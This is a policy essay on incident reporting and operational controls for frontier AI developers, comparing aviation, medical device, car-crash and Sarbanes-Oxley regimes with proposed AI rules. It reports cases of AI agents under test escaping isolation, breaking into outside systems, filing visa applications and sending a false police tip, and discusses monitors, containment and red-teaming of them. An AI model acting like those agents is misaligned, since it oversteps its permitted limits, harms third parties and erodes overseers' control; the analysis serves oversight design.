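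Accident reports come too late to help the people on board. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on the plane. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

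The FAA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to collect reports of near misses. Pilots were wary of confessing to an agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA handed the system to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can send confidential reports to NASA, whose analysts remove the names and warn the industry about hazards. The FAA generally cannot use a report to punish the person who sent it, and it waives the penalty for many unintentional violations if the person reported within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

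The system has received more than two million reports and has revealed hazards that other sources missed. Because people choose whether to report, the number of reports about a hazard does not show how common it is. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but better engines, navigation and training also contributed, and nobody can compare the US with an identical country that lacked the system.

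Several overlapping reporting systems can catch events that a single system would miss. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different types of aviation worker. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the agency's systems capture 91% of collisions between airliners and wildlife. Most of the reports came through one main system, but air traffic staff supplied another 7% and added details to a further 7% that also came from other sources.

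Copying the aviation system does not guarantee the same result. The Federal Railroad Administration created a confidential system for reporting near misses, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined. According to Wei and Heim, some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

### Medical devices and the events that nobody reports

Medical device manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), normally within 30 days, when they learn that a device may have caused a death or serious injury. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that mandatory reports from manufacturers make up 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database.

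Many events still never reach the database, because the manufacturer has to hear of them first. A doctor or nurse must notice that a patient has been harmed, suspect the device instead of the illness, and tell someone who passes the information on. In 1986, Congress's audit office, the GAO, estimated that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. Congress extended the reporting duty to hospitals in 1990, but staff could still fail to recognise an event.

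Power morcellators, for example, went on sale in the early 1990s, but the GAO found that the FDA received its first reports of them spreading cancer only in December 2013. Surgeons use these instruments to cut up tissue, often from the uterus, so that they can remove it through a small incision. If the tissue contains an undetected cancer, the device can spread it. A surgeon whose patient's cancer returned months later could easily have attributed the recurrence to the disease itself rather than to the device.

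The FDA also let certain manufacturers file summaries of known problems outside its public database, and *Kaiser Health News* reported in 2019 that these covered more than a million incidents since 2016. The FDA then ended the programme and published the old records. Until then, a surgeon who checked the database could have concluded that a device was safer than it was.

AI incidents can be as hard to recognise: the Philadelphia police could not have traced the false murder tip to an AI model.

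### Automated cars and the Cruise case

The closest precedent for AI reporting may be an order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued in June 2021. The order required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and the more serious crashes involving driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot. Under the original rules, a company had one day to report a serious crash and had to send an update after ten days. The agency already had the power to demand information about possible safety defects, so it did not need a new law.

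NHTSA warned against using the first figures to compare companies. Over about ten months, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, and Tesla accounted for 273 of them. But Tesla had many more cars with such systems on the road than most of its competitors, and its cars sent crash data to the company automatically. A manufacturer without that connection might hear about a crash only if the driver complained.

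The reports were more useful as leads for investigators. In May 2024, NHTSA began examining Waymo's driverless cars after 22 incidents, including collisions with gates and chains. It had learned of some of these incidents through the crash order. A year later, Waymo recalled about 1,200 cars over the fault, which it had already corrected with new software. Because the order applied to the whole industry at once, there is no obvious comparison group to show whether it reduced injuries.

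The order also depended on companies telling the truth. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it a video that ended before the car moved again, and that the department had learned about the dragging from another agency. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to play the full video to officials, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled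 950 cars to change their software.

NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million, and California's utilities regulator fined it $112,500. Cruise also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Losing its permits hurt Cruise much more than these penalties, which totaled about $2.1 million and were trivial for a business on which General Motors had spent billions.

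The mandatory report helped even though it was incomplete, because leaving information out of it was an offence. But regulators discovered the omission because the crash happened on a public street and there was a full video. The regulators could also take the cars off the road. California's AI law gives the state no similar power to suspend a frontier developer's operations when the developer omits something from a report.

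### What the nine industries have in common

Besides aviation, Wei and Heim examined nuclear power, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They chose industries with well-developed reporting systems, so their study can identify common practices but not prove that these practices made the industries safer. They also did not weigh the costs of reporting against the benefits.

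Industries often separate reporting for accountability from reporting for learning. Mandatory systems usually cover serious harm, send reports to a regulator and can lead to penalties. Voluntary systems collect near misses and minor faults, and often promise not to punish the person reporting. Few systems try to do both, because learning depends on frank reports and people are less frank when they could be fined.

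Near misses are valuable mainly because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. A hospital that studied only major harm would have very few cases to learn from.

Many of the industries also collect reports from several kinds of sources. Pesticide reports, for example, come from farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres. Eight of the nine industries have reporting systems beyond an independent database that anyone can contribute to. AI's main incident databases are still of that type, and most of their leading contributors come from civil society rather than AI companies or government.

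Companies exploit vague definitions. During NHTSA investigations of possible defects, some car manufacturers denied that a fault concerned safety, and in one case the manufacturer later recalled cars for that fault. Fear of lawsuits can also make companies keep fewer records, which leaves investigators with less evidence. For cyber incidents, 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements between them, and this overlap makes the data hard to combine.

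### Which systems reduced harm?

The studies of mines and workplaces are the most convincing evidence that disclosure reduces harm. The evidence on breach laws also suggests this, but it is weaker and more disputed. The other systems have produced reports, and often useful knowledge, but there is no reliable estimate of how much harm they prevented.

| Rule or system | More reports? | Better knowledge? | Less harm? |
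|---|---|---|---|
| Data breach laws | Yes | Victims learn that they are at risk | Perhaps: one study found 6% less identity theft, another no effect |
| Mine records in financial reports | No, the facts were already public | Investors and executives take more notice | Yes: 13% fewer injuries |
| OSHA press releases | No, inspectors found the violations | Other employers learn of the fines | Yes: fewer violations and injuries nearby |
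| Toxics Release Inventory | Yes | The public can compare plants | Unclear: some reported falls do not match measurements |
| Aviation's confidential system | Yes, more than two million | Reveals hazards that other sources miss | Probably, but hard to isolate |
| Medical device reports | Yes, but many events are missing | Uneven: slow for harm that doctors do not link to a device | Hard to isolate |
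| Automated car crash order | Yes | Leads for investigations and recalls | No obvious comparison group |

### How much of this applies to AI?

Researchers will find it much harder to measure the effect of a reporting law on AI developers. Suppose, with invented figures, that six developers together have 20 serious incidents a year, and that a new law reduces the true rate by 13%, the same as the fall in mining injuries. That is fewer than three incidents a year, while chance alone would commonly move the total up or down by four or five. To be reasonably sure of detecting the change, researchers would need about 870 incidents from before the law, or more than 40 years of data, and an equally long period afterwards. Better monitoring would make the effect even harder to measure, because developers would find incidents they used to miss.

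The small number of developers is also an advantage, because an AI regulator could read every report and question the company about each serious one. The NTSB works in a similar way and can learn a great deal from a single crash. The FDA, by contrast, receives about two million device reports a year and cannot look closely at most of them.

Aviation has established methods for finding the cause of an accident. Wei and Heim point out that AI researchers have not yet agreed on how to classify incidents, investigate them or judge whether a remedy worked. An AI developer may have a complete log of what its agent did, which is in some ways better evidence than wreckage. But the log may not show why the model acted as it did, and the model may behave differently when investigators repeat the test.

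AI developers may also have less reason to cooperate than airlines do. Wei and Heim expect competition to discourage voluntary sharing, and note that labour unions, which help run one of the FAA's programmes, hardly exist in the AI industry. The lack of unions is also a reason to doubt that bad publicity would work as well as it did in Johnson's study. But AI engineers are scarce and can easily find other jobs, so their disapproval may carry some weight even without a union.

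AI models change so quickly that some lessons from incidents soon stop being useful. The FAA can order a repair to a type of aircraft that will fly for another 20 years, but an AI developer may have replaced a model before anyone finishes investigating it. Lessons about how a company sets up its tests should last longer. For example, an early warning about the set-up error that gave Claude models internet access could have helped any developer running similar tests, whichever model it was using.

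## Which operational controls could be required, and do they work?

A warning about a faulty test set-up can prevent further incidents only if developers change how they run their tests. Legislators could leave those changes to each company, as American law mostly does now, or require particular controls. The table lists eight controls they could require.

| Control | What it should prevent or reveal | Experience so far |
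|---|---|---|
| Isolation of test systems | Keeps an agent from reaching anything outside the test | Failed at OpenAI in July 2026 |
| Limits on internet access | Reduce what an agent can reach when its task needs a connection | The UK institute allowed access so that agents could download tools, and some went further |
| Monitoring of agents | Reveals unwanted activity while someone can still stop it | Caught the UK institute's incident in three days; OpenAI's alerts did not lead it to stop testing |
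| Tamper-resistant logs | Keep a record that neither an agent nor an employee can quietly change | Only Anthropic's records could show who sent the false police tip |
| Preserved evidence | Stops a company from deleting records before anyone has examined them | Anthropic found its January intrusion in August |
| Response plans | Settle in advance who can halt a test and whom to tell | OpenAI's on-call staff advised in June that the test need not stop |
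| Security of model weights | Stops thieves, or a model itself, from copying the model | In 2025, 11 of 16 companies had published no evidence of it |
| Checks before work resumes | Stop the same failure from happening again | OpenAI restarted its cyber tests four days before the Hugging Face breach began |

Prevention can fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic thought its test systems were offline, so its staff had no reason to look for break-ins. A company therefore needs monitoring and logs even if it believes its systems are isolated. For model weights, however, preventing theft matters much more than keeping a good record of it, because a thief who has copied a model can run it anywhere and the developer cannot get it back.

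### What the federal guidance asks for

The federal standards body NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, on 16 October 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.

The limits an agent compromises in a control incident can be implicit, and they include the measures that let people oversee it. Only "uninstructed" actions count. This excludes anything the operator or an attacker told the agent to do, so following hidden commands planted on a webpage is not by itself a control incident. An incident can happen in development, testing or ordinary use, and it does not have to affect an outsider or involve hacking. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery without permission could qualify.

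This is far wider than California's definition, but people could still dispute what it covers. The false murder tip surely broke an implicit limit, but a lawyer could argue that a model told to invent its own tasks was doing roughly what Anthropic had asked.

The agencies have not described the term consistently either. In a press release four days later, the NSA (2026) referred to significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. If an agent switched off its monitor inside a sealed test, that would be a control incident under the guidance but perhaps not under the press release. This difference would matter a great deal in a statute, though it hardly matters while compliance is voluntary.

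The guidance treats near misses as evidence of weak controls. Developers should define near misses in advance, be able to halt an agent when they detect a near miss, and share what they learn with the three agencies.

**Before an incident**, developers should give an agent only the access its task requires and tell it clearly what it may not do. They should expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. People and AI systems should test the controls before developers rely on them. The agencies also recommend practice drills, outside auditors, and a channel through which third parties can report an incident. A third party can use such a channel only if it knows which developer to contact, and Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. A contact point shared by all developers would have been more useful in that case.

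During an incident, the company should collect evidence and shut down the unwanted activity. Hoefer notes that the agencies want companies to reconstruct what the agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs and find the root cause.

**After an incident**, the company should verify and strengthen its containment before agents resume work, write a report on what went wrong, and tell those affected, the government and the public. Executives should be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and should be told about the risks before they decide, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). This might have changed a decision such as OpenAI's restart on 7 July.

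CyberScoop also interprets the guidance as a warning against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, but the passage it quotes is only about who should test the controls before use. The broader concern is still real. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI monitors because people could not read so much data. Companies could not follow a rule that required humans to review everything, so a sensible rule would have to specify which alerts must reach a person.

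### What would change if the guidance were binding

If the guidance were binding, a company could break the law without causing an incident. An inspector who found that nobody was reading the alerts could order a fix that week, whereas under a reporting duty alone the state would have no role until something had gone wrong. The guidance is also meant for organisations that evaluate agents as well as those that train them, so a binding version could cover testing companies such as Irregular, which the state reporting laws leave out.

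Legislators would have to revise the text before putting it into a statute. Some of its instructions apply only "where possible", which companies could use to excuse almost any omission. Legislators would also need to define how severe an event must be before a company has to report it. The agencies ask each company to devise its own severity scores and leave a common scale for future work. Without a common scale, a cautious company might report thousands of trivial near misses to the government while a less cautious one reported none.

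Voluntary guidance can already have some legal effect. In an American negligence case, a court may consider official guidance and industry custom when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. A developer that ignored all ten practices would therefore have a weaker defense if one of its agents damaged a stranger's business, though the stranger would first have to find out and then be willing to sue.

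### Three ways to write the same rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three kinds of rule. A government can prescribe the measure a company takes, prescribe the result it must achieve, or require it to make a plan, which the government then checks. Each kind might apply to internet access during testing.

| Kind of rule | What the developer must do | What an inspector checks |
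|---|---|---|
| Prescribed measure | Let agents under test connect only to approved sites | The connections |
| Prescribed result | Make sure no agent under test enters a system without its owner's permission | Whether any intrusion happened |
| Required plan | Justify each connection, explain how staff will limit and watch it, and follow the explanation | Whether the plan is adequate and the company followed it |

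A prescribed measure is the easiest to understand and inspect. It might well have prevented the UK institute's incident by making the testers choose which sites their agents needed. It would not have stopped the OpenAI agents, which broke out of a system that was supposed to be closed. It also would not have helped Anthropic much by itself, because the company believed it was already running its tests offline, so the rule would also have to require staff to check the connection before each test. Tests without the internet are also less realistic, and may miss how agents behave when customers use them online.

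A prescribed result would have covered all three cases, whatever the cause, but it can be enforced only if somebody discovers the intrusion. Suppose, to use invented figures, that proper isolation costs a developer $2 million a year and prevents three intrusions a year, and that outsiders discover one intrusion in ten. Without isolation, the developer would expect 0.3 fines a year, so each fine would have to exceed about $6.7 million to make isolation cheaper. California's maximum fine of $1 million would be far too low.

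Coglianese and Lazer favour plans where companies differ too much for one measure to suit them all, and where the government cannot easily assess the result. Food safety is a standard example. American juice and meat processors must identify where contamination could enter and show how they control each point. AI testing fits the description fairly well, since tests vary widely and intrusions are hard to count.

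There is some evidence that even weak planning rules can work, although companies may write plans and not follow them. Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, studied US states that required plants to write plans for reducing toxic chemicals but didn't require them to carry the plans out. Reported releases fell further at those plants than at plants elsewhere. Plants report their own figures to the Toxics Release Inventory, the source of the data, so part of the fall may reflect changes in reporting rather than in actual releases.

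SB 53 already uses this approach in part by requiring large developers to write and follow safety frameworks, but it doesn't assign an official to check regularly whether those frameworks are any good. For internet access, the best rule is probably a plan with two fixed minimums. Staff must confirm before each test that the connection is what they think it is, and someone must monitor the data that leaves. Neither requirement limits what a developer can test. The UK institute caught its incident by monitoring outgoing data.

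### What developers changed after their incidents

When Anthropic published its account of the visa applications in October, it also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It did this within days of briefing the White House, and the step was stricter than most legislators would have been willing to require.

The suspension also came late, since nearly all the visa applications came after Anthropic had published its first account of intrusions. Those intrusions happened in cybersecurity tests, while the visa applications came from a different exercise. A company that fixes the kind of test that failed may leave the same weakness in others, which is a reason for a rule to cover connections in general rather than hacking tests. A company can also end a suspension whenever it likes, and no American law specifies what Anthropic would have to show before reconnecting its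 agents.

OpenAI invested in detection through costly new monitoring, but the industry seems to have found containment easier than detection. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the labs quickly locked their systems down after the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with the models.

Outsiders cannot yet tell how well the changes work, partly because nobody knows how many escapes there were before them. CyberScoop reports that many of the companies' own researchers thought there might have been hundreds or thousands over the summer, but Anthropic's search of 481 million records found only four serious cases. Both could be true if most escapes were minor or if other companies had many more. A fall in known escapes next year would suggest improvement only if the companies searched at least as thoroughly.

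Deliberately attacking controls is a quicker way to learn whether they work. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not found itself. The monitoring could still be useful despite these weaknesses, and Anthropic could now repair them before an agent exploited them.

### Lessons from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

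The best-studied example of compulsory internal controls comes from accounting. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Section 404 makes the managers of a listed company assess its controls over financial reporting every year. For example, a control might bar the employee who approves a payment from also making it. At larger companies, an outside auditor must give a separate opinion on the controls.

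*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compares companies just above and just below $75 million in publicly held shares, because the government let those below the line delay compliance. The two groups were otherwise much alike. Companies that had to comply reported earnings more cautiously, as Congress intended, but compliance was expensive and on balance reduced the market value of small companies.

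Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*. They estimated how many small companies exempt from the auditor's opinion between 2007 and 2014 had weak controls that they had not disclosed. The exemption saved these companies about $388 million in audit fees, but the unrepaired weaknesses reduced earnings by about $719 million, nearly twice as much. Shares were also overpriced by about $935 million until the truth emerged. That figure is partly a transfer from buyers to sellers, so it should not be added to the lost earnings.

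The studies cover different years, which may explain some of the disagreement. The first auditing standard for section 404 was notoriously laborious, and in 2007 regulators replaced it with one that let auditors concentrate on the largest risks. In a 2009 SEC survey, companies that needed the auditor's opinion reported average compliance costs of about $2.9 million a year before the change and $2.3 million after it.

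A cost of that size would be trivial for a leading AI developer, since Anthropic's revenue in one quarter of 2026 was more than 7,000 times as much. An audit of AI controls could easily cost more, because AI evaluators mostly lack the agreed methods that accountants have. The expense could matter for a start-up that trains one large model, as it did for the small companies in Iliev's study.

The audits also miss a lot. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) examined companies that later had to correct their accounts because of poor controls, and found that only a minority had admitted to the weakness at the time. Researchers could discover this because corrected accounts are public and everyone agrees that they show an error. Regulators could judge AI audits the same way, by checking whether companies with clean audits later reported incidents,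 but only if the law required companies to report them.

### What developers could report about internal use

AI models do some of their most consequential work inside the companies that build them. A model that writes training code or prepares data could damage its successor, and the public might never use either version. SB 53 lets large developers decide most of what goes into their regular summaries of internal risk.

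*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests that disclosures cover any model that does sensitive work, such as AI research, safety testing or maintaining core systems, even if customers can use it too. This is sensible because, if the duty covered only unreleased models, a developer could stop reporting on a model the day it was released, even if the model was still writing training code.

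Their full list has four categories: what the models can do, how the company uses them, what safeguards it has, and how it governs their use. They would give priority to four disclosures that they think are useful and fairly cheap:

- the worrying behaviours that the company monitors, and what it plans to do if it sees one
- how far its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models
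- the safeguards on internal models
- the share of changes to its training process that a human expert reviews, and how.

The last item could be the most revealing. If the share reviewed by people at a company fell from 80% to 20% in a year, a regulator would know before anything went wrong that human oversight was weakening. The company could keep the share high by reviewing hastily, so the review method matters too.

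Some of the other items would be awkward to publish. If a developer disclosed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might do the same. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that developers publish a summary and give the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of their own models changed significantly. Reports tied to product launches would miss work that never leads to a product.

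Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would find such reports hard to verify, but they think companies have little reason to mislead because a written record could later expose them. That seems optimistic, because a false statement about an internal system puts its author at risk only if someone else can inspect the system. They also recognise that companies have an incentive not to look for bad findings. They do not estimate the cost, but they expect most of it to come from making the first inventory of models.

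Anthropic reportedly tested Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before allowing wide internal use. A regulator could easily require every developer to do the same. But a day may be too short, given that Anthropic took about seven months to notice one of its models' intrusions.

### Will fixed controls go out of date?

Rules based on security advice can stay in force after the advice turns out to be wrong. For years, experts told organisations to make staff change their passwords regularly. NIST advised against this in 2017 because people responded by choosing weaker passwords, but the payment card industry's rules went on requiring a change every 90 days. AI is changing faster than password security did, so a legislature that prescribed the best containment methods of 2026 might oblige companies to maintain them long after agents had learned to get past them.

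One remedy is to let an agency write the details and revise them. The 2007 change to the Sarbanes-Oxley auditing standard is an encouraging precedent, since regulators cut the cost within three years and Congress did not have to reopen the law. But revision can be slow, because a federal agency normally has to publish a proposal, consider comments and defend the result in court. Since 2024, American courts have also given less weight to agencies' interpretations of the law, so a legislature would have to explicitly grant the power to write and revise the details.

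A law could instead refer to a technical standard and follow it as it changes. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update to NIST's main guide on responding to cyber incidents as future work, along with clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users. But the workshop took place in May, before the summer's best-known break-ins, and NIST did not publish the findings until November. The guide was not revised between 2012 and 2025, so a company that complied with it in 2024 was following 12-year-old advice.

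Plans go out of date more slowly than fixed rules, because a company can change its methods without waiting for anyone else. But they require more skilled inspectors. An official with a checklist can tell whether a connection is on the approved list, while judging a novel containment plan takes someone with the expertise to write one, and developers can pay such people far more than a government can.

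The objection applies much more strongly to some controls than to others. A particular way of isolating an agent may be obsolete in a year. Other industries have long had duties to keep records, to name a person who can stop a test, and to find the cause of a failure before restarting, and better models do not make these duties less useful. A legislature could safely put them in a statute and leave the technical measures to standards and plans.

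## How should a reporting rule be designed?

Legislators have to decide how much of a reporting duty to put in the statute and how much to leave to an agency. Arnold and Llerena would give an agency limited power to revise the list of reportable events, because the most informative events will change as people come to understand AI agents better. In 2026, an authority might want a report on every agent that breaks into a website to find a test's answers, but by 2028 it might have little use for the five-hundredth such report. However, companies also need to know which events they have to report at any given time.

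### Harm or information?

The state laws mostly require reports only after harm occurs. Arnold and Llerena object that a law limited to deaths, injuries and billion-dollar losses produces reports of events that the government would have heard about anyway. They would require a report when an event is likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. Unexpected behaviour, a security failure, or a sign of advanced ability in biology or hacking could qualify. Stolen model weights and loss of control would count before anyone was hurt. In a GovAI brief, Zaheed Kara proposes extending compulsory reporting to near misses.

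These wider triggers depend on judgement. A developer can say it expected its agents to try such things, and even an honest developer may not know whether an ability is "advanced". Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between an incident and a near miss as an open problem. If an agent steals a password but never uses it, that could count as either.

Legislators could avoid much of this argument by listing events that appear in logs, such as an agent under test sending data outside its permitted network or using a password that nobody gave it. A fixed list will miss new kinds of failure, which Arnold and Llerena particularly want to hear about, so the law would also need a general clause. The law could spare a company from a fine if the company misread that clause in good faith.

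Arnold and Llerena would also set a broader trigger for reports that take less work. A broad trigger is reasonable if the company only has to send a short notice, while incidents that meet the narrow definitions in today's laws could require longer reports.

Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. One solution is to require a single report for each cause, updated with the number of times the failure has happened. Anthropic could then have covered all its visa applications in one report. A company whose agents committed ten break-ins through the same fault would have to report the total, even if no single break-in was serious enough to report on its own.

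### Four events under five rules

The table applies five definitions to three real events and an invented near miss. In the invented case, an agent in a sealed test finds a software flaw that would give it internet access and writes a program to exploit the flaw. A monitor halts the agent before the program runs. The table assumes that every model is above the compute threshold of the law in question. That may not be true of Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model that sent the false police tip.

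| Event | California SB 53 | EU law | FRONTIER Act (bill) | Federal "control incident" (voluntary) | GovAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Probably not; state officials said no | Doubtful | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Visa applications | No | Probably not | Doubtful | Probably | Probably |
| False police tip | No | Probably not | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably |
| Invented near miss | No | No | Probably not | No, but developers should share the lessons | Yes, if serious enough |

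The doubts about the FRONTIER Act arise because it does not define "loss of control". OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed system and took over accounts elsewhere, which fits most meanings of the phrase. Anthropic could have stopped the model that filed the visa forms at any time, so the company could argue that it never lost control of the model and only failed to notice what the model was doing.

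Under the federal definition, the visa model went beyond its instructions by leaving the practice form, though a lawyer could question whether 20 incomplete applications were "significant". The police tip is harder to classify because Anthropic had told the model to make up its own tasks. GovAI's proposal probably covers both events, since it extends to testing and internal use, but this depends on how serious an event has to be before it must be reported.

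No current or proposed statute in the table clearly covers the hypothetical near miss, even though it could have become another Hugging Face breach if the monitor had been a minute slower. California's deception category might apply if the agent had also hidden the program from its developer, but only if the test was not meant to provoke deception and the event showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

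### Would wide triggers bury the agency?

Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, wants incident reporting that is "not overly burdensome" for industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Leader Explores Changes in Incident Reporting Rules* (2026). Reporting also burdens those who receive the reports. American banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, a median of about 4% of such reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. Banks file so many reports because they risk a penalty for missing a suspicious payment but usually not for reporting an innocent one.

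The lobby group stood to benefit from that finding, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. Still, AI developers would face a similar incentive if a rule combined a broad reporting trigger with a heavy fine.

Wei and Heim give an estimate of about 300 near misses for every harmful event. Nobody knows the ratio for AI. If it were the same, and the industry had 20 harmful incidents a year, an agency would receive 6,000 near-miss reports a year, or about 24 every working day.

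A staffed agency could handle 6,000 AI reports a year. When CISA proposed a reporting rule for critical infrastructure in 2024, it expected the rule to produce about 210,000 reports over 11 years and cost the federal government about $1.2 billion. That is roughly $5,700 a report, including setup costs. At that rate, 6,000 AI reports would cost about $34 million a year, less than a fifth of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A fee on large developers could easily cover this.

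Skilled people may be harder to find than money. The EU's AI Office had a little over 125 staff in 2025 for all its work, from supporting research to enforcing the AI Act. Arnold and Llerena expect governments to rely partly on outside auditors, but evaluators such as METR are small too.

Triage, or sorting reports by urgency, makes the work manageable. At least two analysts read each report to NASA's aviation system, looking first for hazards that need an immediate warning. AI developers could do the first sort themselves. Sidhu and colleagues warn that automated monitors already produce so many alerts that checking them takes a lot of staff time, so a duty to forward every alert would be useless. A better rule would require individual reports of serious near misses and a quarterly count of the rest by type.

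This depends on a common scale of severity, which the AI industry does not yet have. The agency should therefore publish one, with examples, before the duty to report near misses takes effect. It could also start with a narrow set of near misses, such as attempted escapes from a test, and widen the set once it knew how many reports to expect.

### Which models, and whose?

GovAI wants reporting duties to cover models in testing and internal use, as do Arnold and Llerena. Developers are likely to use their most capable models before anyone else does, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. If those models speed up their developers' research, outsiders could fall further behind in understanding what AI can do.

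One objection is that tests are meant to find failures, and a developer that had to report every alarming result would have a reason to run easier tests. The law can reduce this problem by treating whatever a test was meant to provoke as a result and anything that crosses the test's boundary as an incident. In a hacking test, for example, writing an attack program is a result, but using it on a stranger's server is an incident. The near miss in the table lies between the two, because the agent wrote a program to escape from the test but never ran it. A company might fairly ask to keep such a report confidential, since it would describe a weakness in the company's defences and perhaps an unreleased model.

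Arnold and Llerena point out that requiring a company to report the findings of its own risk assessments gives it a reason not to look for risks, unless the law sets minimum requirements for those assessments. They would also make reporting periodic, so that a company would not have to rush an assessment before a release.

Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that even a law covering every model inside OpenAI and Anthropic would miss much of the danger. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Once people download such a model, its developer may have no way to see what they do with it. By early 2026, developers had also released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, many of which let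 an agent browse the web or control a computer.

Matias and Zhang want laws to account for an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting in which it works, since a compute threshold reflects none of these. They would extend reporting across the supply chain, from the company that trains a model to the business that uses it, and build a channel that makes reporting easy. They also want strong standards for declaring conflicts of interest, because companies should not be the only source of information about their own failures.

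Their proposal would cover failures that no frontier developer can observe, but it could place duties on thousands of small companies, many of which would not recognise a reportable event. Requiring reports from frontier developers and the largest operators of agents, and offering everyone else a voluntary channel, would capture many of the same failures at lower cost. Reports from outsiders are useful under either design. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

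### A quick notice, then a full report

In 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then sent an email to a general public inbox. The company later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

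A single deadline forces a choice between speed and completeness. A short deadline makes the company describe an event it does not yet understand, and its staff may spend the first day writing to officials instead of stopping the agent. But if the deadline is long, the authority hears nothing while the harm may be spreading. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where fast reporting would interfere with fixing the problem, the law should require only a simple notice at first, then a fuller report once the company has resolved the event or when officials ask for it. The EU's Code of Practice already has companies report in stages.

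They would reserve the fastest deadlines for a few severe events and think cases like the Hugging Face breach may allow more time. That may be right for the authority, which could have done little in the first few days. Victims need to know sooner because they may have to change passwords, disconnect systems or preserve evidence that the developer does not have. A rule could give the developer 24 hours to warn anyone whose systems its agents have entered and 72 hours to notify the authority. It should also require the developer to send the warning to the victim's security contact, if there is one, and confirm that someone has received it.

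The first notice need only give the time of the event, the systems affected, whether the activity has stopped, and a contact person. Some of this will turn out to be wrong. The law should let companies correct honest early mistakes freely and punish only statements they knew to be false. If it punished honest mistakes, lawyers would remove anything useful from the notice.

To show how worrying the event was, the full report should state how hard the test system was to escape from, whether the instructions put strong pressure on the model to succeed, how the model's safeguards differed from those on public models, and how much effort it took to stop. Arnold and Llerena take several of these questions from Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher. An agent's escape through an open connection is evidence of a careless set-up, while its discovery of an unknown flaw in a well-built system is evidence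 of unusual ability. California's short form does not distinguish between the two. Arnold and Llerena add that the authority needs power to ask further questions, because no form can cover every detail that will matter.

### What should stay secret?

Arnold and Llerena want governments to protect trade secrets but still be able to warn the public and vulnerable companies. They also value public scrutiny, because many of the most useful questions after the Hugging Face breach came from academics, online sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors.

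Removing the company's name is a common compromise, and Arnold and Llerena would allow companies to anonymise and combine some reports. Anonymity works well in aviation, where there are thousands of pilots. But the United States has about six leading AI developers, so readers could often guess which one had been testing a powerful hacking model in a given month. A report detailed enough to be useful to other developers may also reveal which company filed it.

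A better compromise is to delay publication. The first notice could stay confidential while the company repairs the fault, and a public version of the full report could follow within, say, 90 days. The authority should approve any redactions, because a company that chooses its own will be tempted to remove embarrassing details as well as dangerous ones. The authority could keep some details secret for longer, such as a working attack method that has no fix.

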